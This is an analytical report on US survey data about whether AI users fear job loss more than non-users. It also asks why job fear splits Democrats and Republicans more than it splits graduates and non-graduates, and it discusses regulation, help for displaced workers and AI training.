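The Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't show whether AI users are more afraid for their jobs than non-users, because neither Reuters nor Ipsos published separate fear figures for the two groups. Two large US studies found that workers who use AI a lot see somewhat more risk to their own jobs, but other surveys found no clear difference or the opposite. It's unclear how much of any difference comes from using AI, since the people who use it most tend to have the jobs most exposed to it.

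### A misreading of the poll

At least one article treated the poll as if it had settled the question. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, published on the technology site Gadget Review, da Costa called educated AI users "the most worried about AI stealing their jobs" and claimed that people fear AI more as they come to understand it.

The published results support neither claim. Reuters described household job fear as fairly even by education, so graduates as a whole can't have been much more worried than non-graduates. None of the published questions were about how well people understand AI. The figures for use and fear are separate totals, so they don't show whether the graduates who use AI are the ones who are afraid.

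If fear among graduates matches the national 53%, then in a group of 100 graduates, 50 of whom regularly use AI, anywhere from 3 to all 50 of the users could be afraid. At least 3 must be, because the 50 users and 53 fearful graduates add up to 103.

| Out of 100 graduates | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI and are afraid | 3 | 50 |
| Use AI and are not afraid | 47 | 0 |
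| Don't use AI and are afraid | 50 | 3 |
| Don't use AI and are not afraid | 0 | 47 |
| **Fear among users** | **6%** | **100%** |
| **Fear among non-users** | **100%** | **6%** |

Fear among graduates who use AI could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 100%. For non-graduates, of whom 34% use AI, the same method gives a range from 0% to 100%. The extremes are implausible, but the totals alone can't show where in each range the true figure falls.

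### Why similar fear doesn't rule out an effect

Graduates seem about as afraid for their jobs as non-graduates despite using AI much more, but this doesn't show that using AI has no effect on fear. The gap in use is 16 points, so even a large effect would produce only a small difference in fear between the two groups.

Suppose that *b* percent of non-users are afraid, that fear is *d* points higher among users, and that both figures are the same for graduates and non-graduates. If nothing else differs, fear in each group depends only on how many of its members use AI:

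graduates: *b* + 0.50*d*

non-graduates: *b* + 0.34*d*

gap: 0.16*d*

For example, if 45% of non-users and 65% of users were afraid, 55% of graduates and 51.8% of non-graduates would be afraid, with a national average of 53%. The 20-point difference between users and non-users would produce a gap of only 3.2 points between graduates and non-graduates. That is barely above the 3-point threshold for statistical significance, and Reuters could reasonably have called the two groups fairly even.

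| Difference in fear between users and non-users | Gap between graduates and non-graduates |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 points | 3.2 points |
| 30 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 points | 8.0 points |

If the share of people who fear for their jobs were 50 points higher among AI users than among non-users, Reuters probably would not have described the fear as even between graduates and non-graduates. With a difference of 20 or 30 points, it still might have. The same is true if users are less afraid, except that non-graduates would then be the more fearful group.

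Even a very large effect of AI use on fear is possible if something else offsets it. A 30-point effect would make graduates 4.8 points more afraid than non-graduates, but higher pay could offset that gap almost exactly if it made graduates 5 points less afraid. The calculation also assumes that using AI affects graduates and non-graduates equally, which a British experiment gives some reason to doubt.

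### Worry among heavy users, light users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys come closer to answering this because they report worry by how often people use AI. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked 1,330 adults how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. It defined light users as people who had used AI once or twice or a few times in the past month, and heavy users as people who had used it many times or almost every day.

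Annenberg didn't repeat that question in June and July. Instead, it asked 1,320 adults, most of whom had also taken the earlier survey, what impact AI would have on employment and jobs over the next ten years.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February–March: own job or hours** | | | |
| Worried, all adults | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Not working | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Worried, leaving out those not working | About 46% | About 39% | About 42% |
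| **June–July: employment and jobs** | | | |
| Negative impact | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Very negative impact | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Positive impact | 7% | 10% | 16% |

Heavy AI users were the most worried group among all adults, but non-users were the most worried among people with jobs. The order changes because so many non-users were not working. Neither ranking is reliable. Only about 110 non-users had jobs, so after allowing for the design effect, worry among employed heavy users could be from about 17 points lower to about 10 points higher than among employed non-users.

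People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried age group and the most likely to use AI heavily, so heavy users would be a little more worried than non-users, on average, even if using AI had no effect on worry.

The June–July results are clearer. Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm employment, but they were 15 points less likely to expect a very negative impact, a gap that chance would not easily produce. They were also more than twice as likely to expect a positive impact. Graduates showed a similar mix of hope and pessimism in the Ipsos survey for the Groundwork Collaborative.

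People's answers about their AI use may also be too inconsistent to group them reliably by use. The share who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the two surveys. Among those who took both, the correlation between their answers was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some may have changed their habits, but if others ended up in the wrong group, the surveys will understate any real difference in worry between groups.

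### Two studies that found more fear among users

Hartley and colleagues asked US workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that generative AI would cost them their job within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it for work and 18% among those who didn't. Among non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of users.

Fear also rose with the amount of use. Every ten extra hours a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among workers in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, education, gender and race. This increase is modest, given that the median user spends five hours a week with AI.

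The other study, Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, uses Gallup's panel, which surveyed workers four times between 2023 and early 2026. It found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Only 3% to 4% of all workers gave that answer, so the gap in percentage points is smaller than the ratio suggests. It was widest in 2024, at 6.7 points.

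*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper on the same data, estimates that frequent AI users were 3 to 12.9 percentage points more likely to see their job as at risk, depending on the method. Its measure also includes workers who thought job loss was somewhat likely.

### Two surveys that found less

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an Economic Innovation Group survey of more than 1,500 US workers, found that people who didn't use AI were 18 points more likely than users to call it a threat to their career and 31 points more likely to call it a threat to jobs in general. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, also found that those who used AI least worried most.

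The wording of the questions probably explains part of the conflict. The Economic Innovation Group's respondents had to choose whether AI was an opportunity for their career, a threat to it or roughly neutral. A programmer who enjoys using AI but thinks it might replace them could pick only one. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the danger, so the same programmer could report a high risk without denying the benefits.

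AI users seem to expect more change than non-users do. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that users were more likely to expect AI to affect their own job opportunities in the long run. That could make them both more hopeful and more afraid.

All of these results are compatible with fear being fairly even across education levels. The table below multiplies each survey's difference between AI users and non-users by 0.16.

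| Survey | Fear among users | Resulting fear among graduates, compared with non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | 7 points higher | 1.1 points higher |
| Makridis | 3 to 12.9 points higher | 0.5 to 2.1 points higher |
| Economic Innovation Group | 18 points lower | 2.9 points lower |

The surveys measure fear and use differently, so the last column is only a rough guide. But in its own data, the Economic Innovation Group found both a large difference between users and non-users and no statistically significant difference by education.

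### What people do with AI matters too

Comparing users with non-users hides large differences among users. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports on a December 2025 survey that asked workers whether AI had made them feel more productive. The estimates below adjust for income, industry, age, education and other characteristics.

| "More productive since the introduction of AI" | Share of workers in the analysis | Worried about losing their job to AI |
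|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% |

Workers who strongly disagreed had generally not handed any tasks to AI. The neutral group had handed over some tasks but did not feel more productive, and was the most likely to report unmanageable new expectations at work. This group's fear may therefore have as much to do with falling behind as with what AI can do.

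The low figure for the most productive users is less certain. The whole survey had about 1,300 respondents, so 6% of the workers in the analysis is fewer than 80 people. In an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people, by contrast, those who reported the biggest gains in speed were the most worried about losing their jobs, according to The National CIO Review's *Increased AI Exposure Is Changing Perceptions of Job Security and Productivity*. But working faster isn't quite the same as feeling more productive. A translator who finishes in half the time may wonder whether the agency still needs as many translators.

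Fear of job loss also varies with what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided AI users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half. In the less fearful half, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful half. Programming was more common in the more fearful half, at 16.9% compared with 12.8%. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people feel more threatened when AI does the central part of their job than when it helps them draft something.

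AI use and fear of job loss could be linked because using AI changes how afraid people are, because fear changes how much they use it, or because their jobs affect both.

### Does using AI change fear?

Experiments are the best way to test this, because they randomly assign people to use AI. Two good ones exist, but both date from 2023, when AI was far less capable and few workplaces had adopted it.

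In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and had half of them sign up for ChatGPT partway through. That half then worked about 40% faster than the others. They became both more concerned and more excited about AI's future effects on their occupation.

Both feelings had faded in the follow-up survey two weeks later, but 34% of the ChatGPT group had still used it for their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. If use itself caused lasting fear, some of the extra concern should have remained. The initial worry may have been mostly surprise, since 68% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before.

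The other experiment included people without degrees. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely or never used them. Everyone completed three tasks, including improving an email about a dispute at work, and about half were told to use ChatGPT.

Using AI didn't make people more likely to expect AI or other technology to replace them within five years, whether or not they had a degree. It made them 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial. But few people in either group expected to lose their job, so the experiment could have missed an increase of a few points.

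Haslberger and colleagues found one difference by education, when they asked about losing a job to someone with better technological skills. Among people without a degree, 6% of those who worked alone thought this likely, compared with 14% of those who used ChatGPT. Among people with a degree, the shares were 11% for those who worked alone and 8% for those who used ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance.

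If that pattern held more widely, using AI would raise fear among non-graduates and lower it among graduates, and the 0.16 calculation would no longer apply. An 8-point increase among the 34% of non-graduates who use AI would add 2.7 points to non-graduates' overall fear, while a 3-point decrease among the 50% of graduates who use it would take 1.5 points off graduates' overall fear. Other things being equal, non-graduates would be about 4 points more afraid than graduates. But this was one of many results the experiment tested, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

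Both experiments measured the effect of a short chatbot session. Using AI every day for a year, while it improves and takes over more of the work, could feel very different. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers warn that people may see more risk to their jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

Some survey evidence suggests that experience with AI makes people who worry about its effect on workers in general more likely to worry about their own jobs. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) analyzed Pew's survey from December 2022. Among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, 59% of heavy users expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of other workers. Among those who didn't expect a major general impact, about 9% of each group expected one on themselves.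 Ford accepts that people may use AI more because they already see its relevance to their job. Workers who expected a "major impact" could also have had a positive one in mind.

### Does fear change how much people use AI?

Fear of losing their jobs could make some people avoid AI and others learn it to keep up. These effects could cancel out in a survey even if both were strong.

The best evidence that fear reduces use comes from an experiment with 2,000 managers in the US and UK, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. Managers who watched a video about AI displacing workers were less willing to adopt AI for their organizations or argue for it than those who watched an unrelated video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That drop would move a typical manager from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom third. But the managers were only stating their intentions, and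 they may have been thinking of their staff's jobs rather than their own.

Workers rarely give fear as their reason for avoiding AI. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), about a quarter of non-users who had AI tools available at work said they had tried AI there and not found it helpful, and about two in ten didn't feel prepared to use it well. Fewer cited worry about jobs. The economist Anders Humlum told Chicago Booth that very few of the Danish workers in his survey avoided ChatGPT because they feared being replaced. People may not like to admit to fear, but these answers make it unlikely that many workers avoid AI mainly because of it.

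The link is also weak among people who haven't started a career. *Career-related psychological cognitions and career exploration behavior among Chinese college students* found that students who felt less secure about their careers used AI slightly more, but the correlation was 0.095, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. The link disappeared after the study adjusted for students' confidence in their career skills and how useful they found AI.

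### Does the job affect both?

A programmer is likely to use AI more than a janitor does, and also has more reason to fear that AI could do a programmer's job. Such differences between occupations would make AI use and fear of job loss correlate even if neither affected the other.

There is good evidence that exposure matters on its own. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed ones, whether or not they used AI. But exposure probably doesn't explain all of the 7-point gap between users and non-users, because it would account for only 5 points even if every user had a more exposed job and every non-user a less exposed one.

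The link between fear and hours of use also remained within occupational groups, but those groups are broad. "Computer and mathematical occupations" includes both programmers and people who repair office networks, so workers in the same group may face quite different risks.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a European study, found that workers who used AI were more likely to say that technology had taken over some of their tasks. The link vanished when the study compared people in the same occupation. The study covered tasks already lost rather than fear of losing a job, but a link between AI use and fear could vanish in the same way.

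The kind of work people do could also make AI users less afraid. Many of the Kenyan freelancers saw the growing demand for people to help train AI as a chance to earn more. Someone who does that work will probably use AI more, and worry about it less, than a freelance writer who is losing clients to it.

Gallup found that 23% of US employees whose organization had adopted AI thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all US employees. An employer that brings in AI may also be cutting jobs or reorganizing, which could frighten staff whether or not they use AI.

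How people are managed seems to matter most for those who use AI often. Makridis found that the extra fear among frequent users was 6.8 points smaller for workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points smaller for those who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing. These differences held when the study followed the same workers over time, so they don't just reflect some people being more anxious than others. Among people who rarely used AI, management made little difference to this fear. Frequent users may be reacting partly to what they think their employer will do with AI, as well as to what they have seen AI do.

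## Why does fear divide the parties but not the education groups?

Democrats fear AI job losses more than Republicans do, probably because they have less trust in the government and the companies behind AI. Graduates and non-graduates differ much less in that trust. Democrats are more likely to be graduates, but this explains almost none of the party gap.

### The party gap in June

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats feared a job loss in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans and 51% of independents and others. The 14-point gap between the parties is larger than the roughly 4 points that chance could produce. Regular AI use hardly differed, at 38% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans and 39% of independents and others.

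The gap between the parties comes entirely from people who said they were very concerned. Ipsos found that 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans gave that answer, while 26% of each party were somewhat concerned.

Among people who gave an opinion, 66% of Democrats, 60% of independents and others, and 51% of Republicans were concerned. Independents look closer to Republicans when non-answers are included, because 15% of them were unsure or skipped the question, about twice the share in either party.

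### Democrats' larger share of graduates

Education probably explains little of the gap between the parties. Reuters notes next to these figures that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates, but that would make Democrats more afraid only if graduates were more afraid than other people, and Reuters described the fear as fairly even by education.

Reuters doesn't give each party's share of graduates. Suppose it is 45% for Democrats and 30% for Republicans, and that graduates are 3 points more afraid than non-graduates. The 15-point difference in graduates would then add

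0.15 × 3 = 0.45

or less than half a point of the 14. To produce the whole gap, graduates would have to be 93 points more afraid. If non-graduates were the more fearful group, the extra graduates would make Democrats slightly less afraid.

The reverse calculation shows why a clear party split barely appears in the figures by education. If 38% of independents and others also have degrees, about 35% of graduates are Democrats and 26% are Republicans, while about 26% of non-graduates are Democrats and 36% are Republicans. If fear depended only on party, the share who are afraid would be 53.5% among graduates and 52.2% among non-graduates, a difference so small that Reuters would surely have described the groups as even.

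Education also does not predict which party uses AI more. Democrats had 15 points more graduates than Republicans, which should make them about 2.4 points more likely to use AI regularly (0.15 × 16), but they were 3 points less likely. Some Democrats may avoid AI because they distrust it.

A CBS News (2026) poll allows the same check with published figures, although it breaks down answers by education only for white adults. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS from May 13 to May 15. The table shows four of the answers.

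| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | White graduates | White non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will decrease the number of US jobs | 74% | 56% | 73% | 66% |
| Government policy will not make sure AI is used appropriately | 80% | 47% | 72% | 67% |
| AI companies are trying to replace human workers | 83% | 71% | 80% | 77% |
| AI companies are trying to give themselves more power | 83% | 75% | 82% | 79% |

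The share expecting fewer jobs differed by 18 points between the parties and by 7 points between the education groups. A 15-point difference in the parties' shares of graduates would therefore account for about 1 of the 18 points. The parties' racial makeup probably narrows the gap between them, because Black adults mostly vote Democratic and only 54% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 69% of white adults.

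### The parties switched places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's (Daily Maverick, 2023). Democrats were already attracting more graduates then, so education can't explain why they are now more worried than Republicans.

Four other series show a similar change. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers confidence in AI to act in the public interest. YouGov's *Liberals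 are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives rather than parties.

| Measure | Source | Republicans, before | Democrats, before | Republicans, after | Democrats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 and 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | 59% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024 and 2026 | Pew Research Center | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
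| Confident that AI will act in the public interest, 2024 and 2026 | Rutgers University | 45% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 and 2026 | YouGov | 45% (conservatives) | 42% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 61% (liberals) |

The obvious political change in between is that Trump replaced Biden as president in January 2025. People may trust a technology more when their own side is in charge of it. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. In a Harris poll it reports, the gap between the parties' ratings of OpenAI grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026, with Republicans rating it higher. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the gap in its ratings was only 1 point. If Democrats had simply turned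 against AI, the gap should have been large for both companies.

The change of president can't fully explain the divide, because Democrats' concern was already growing under Biden, from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. AI also improved a lot over these years, which could have worried Democrats more than Republicans for reasons unrelated to who was president. None of these series is about job loss.

### Views of the economy

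Someone who thinks the economy is in bad shape has more reason to fear losing a job, whatever the cause. In the June poll, 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of the economy, compared with 66% of Republicans. In a September 2025 YouGov poll, 14% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans thought the US economy was doing better than other countries' economies.

These gaps are several times larger than the gap in household job fear, so views of the economy can have only a limited influence on that fear. Nearly half of Republicans fear that someone in their household will lose a job to AI, even though most approve of the president's record. Pollsters could measure the influence by asking the same people about losing a job for reasons unrelated to AI. If Democrats were 14 points more worried about that too, the party gap would have little to do with AI.

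### Trust in government and companies

Trust fits the pattern best because it divides the parties much more than the education groups. In the CBS poll, the parties were 33 points apart on whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while white graduates and non-graduates were only 5 points apart.

If people who doubt the government were 20 points more likely to fear a job loss than people who don't, Democrats would be 6.6 points more likely to fear one than Republicans (0.33 × 20), which is almost half of the actual gap. Graduates would be only 1 point more likely to fear one than non-graduates (0.05 × 20).

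The 20 points are invented, but CBS News (2026) reports that people who doubt the government are especially likely to expect AI to cost jobs. Part of that link could arise because Democrats are more likely to give both answers. Comparing doubters with other people in the same party would show how much of the link party does not explain.

Trust in companies differs by party too. Pew found in February 2026 that 65% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 53% of Republicans. The two parties were almost level in 2024. Companies decide whether to replace workers, so distrust of them is more directly connected to job fear than distrust of the government is. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that only 35% of Republicans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 41% a year earlier.

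Democrats and Republicans with the same education may also do different kinds of work. A Democratic graduate might be more likely to edit a magazine, and a Republican one to run a construction firm. Such differences could account for some of the gap, but none of these polls breaks down job fear by both party and occupation.

### Strength of concern, and the September polls

Democrats are also more worried about AI in general. In the June poll, 47% of Democrats were very concerned about its increased use, compared with 32% of Republicans. That 15-point gap is almost the same as the 14-point gap in strong concern about a job loss in the household. Many people may have based their answers to both questions on their general feeling about AI.

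The parties differ mostly over how serious AI's risks are. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But in a September survey for The Economist, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

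That 24-point gap doesn't necessarily mean the parties have moved further apart since June, because the question was new. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI development was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points (YouGov, 2026).

National concern about AI has grown since the summer. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11% said the impact was positive. These figures don't show whether fear of job loss in respondents' households has also risen, or whether it is still similar across education groups.

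### What people want done

The CBS question about government policy measured what people expected, not what they wanted. Someone who wants strict rules and someone who wants none could both doubt that the government will handle AI well.

When polls ask what people want, majorities in both parties support more AI regulation. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The July Rutgers survey asked what the government should do and found a much smaller party gap, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favor of strict regulation. Annenberg's question also required people to judge the government's record, which is probably why it divided the parties more. Rutgers used a non-random online sample, so its exact figures are less reliable.

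In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slower AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a survey of workers earning under $50,000, in which 70% favored halting work on AI that might eliminate large numbers of jobs and 49% thought they could lose their own job to AI.

None of these results has a breakdown by education, so the CBS poll is the best evidence on whether graduates and non-graduates agree. Majorities at every education level in that poll doubted that the government would ensure appropriate use of AI.

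### Would both education groups support help for displaced workers?

If graduates and non-graduates are equally afraid of losing their jobs, both have a personal reason to support help for people who lose theirs. A politician could present retraining or better unemployment benefits as insurance for accountants and warehouse workers alike. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. With support that high, a large education group is unlikely to be against the idea.

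Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* found that at least half of Democrats and half of Republicans were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred. A proposal could therefore win support before the issue becomes a test of party loyalty.

But it's easy to want a plan when the question doesn't mention taxes or who would qualify. Harbath's question also combines regulation with job protection, so some of the 81% may want only one of them. Graduates and non-graduates could also want different things. A laid-off financial analyst with a year's savings might want help moving into a new profession, while an office clerk with no savings needs money for next month's rent. A program that replaced a fixed share of lost wages would pay the analyst more than the clerk, while one with a low cap on payments might do little for the analyst.

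People who distrust the government may also doubt it would run such a program well. Fear may not be the main reason people support it, since they can want help for workers in other professions without fearing for their own household.

Help for displaced workers might draw support from both education groups, but their similar levels of fear are only weak evidence that it would. A pollster could test this by describing three programs and their costs, then reporting support for each by education and by whether respondents fear job loss in their household. Telling a random half of respondents that a particular party sponsors the programs would also show how much that support splits along party lines.

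### Would AI training reassure people?

People who have used AI are generally more positive about it. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Navigator Research found that daily and weekly users viewed AI far more favorably than others did. If unfamiliarity causes some of the fear, AI lessons could reduce it.

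In CBS's poll, 57% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 70% of those aged 45 to 64. CBS similarly suggests this may be because young people know AI better. But graduates also tend to use AI more, and white graduates were more likely than white non-graduates to expect job losses, so familiarity alone can't explain both results.

Other surveys also find that young people are worried about AI. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that younger voters were the most likely both to use AI and to worry about its long-term economic effects. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

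Among adults of all ages, greater familiarity with AI hasn't been enough to keep worry from growing. Gallup found that 70% considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, while the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 75% to 79%. These figures don't show that learning about AI made people more afraid, because AI itself improved over the same period.

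Using AI every day doesn't remove the worry either. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily users were much more likely than adults overall to say they understood the basics of AI, but they correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it, compared with 48% for all adults. Training could teach people more than casual use does, but those who learn more about what AI can do might find good reasons to worry.

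Graduates and non-graduates were about equally afraid of job loss in the June poll, but this is not good evidence against training, because even a large effect of AI use on fear could be almost invisible in a comparison between the two groups. A better objection is that training doesn't remove the main danger. Suppose AI lets each of ten bookkeepers do twice as much work, but their firm has no more work to give them. The firm then needs only five, however well all ten use AI. Training might help one bookkeeper keep a job that would otherwise go to a colleague, but it wouldn't save the other five jobs.

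Training may still be worth paying for if it helps people find work or do their jobs better, but there is little evidence that it calms them. A good test would be to offer a course to randomly chosen workers and ask them about their jobs again six months later. By then, they would know whether their employer had used the time saved to take on more work or to cut staff.
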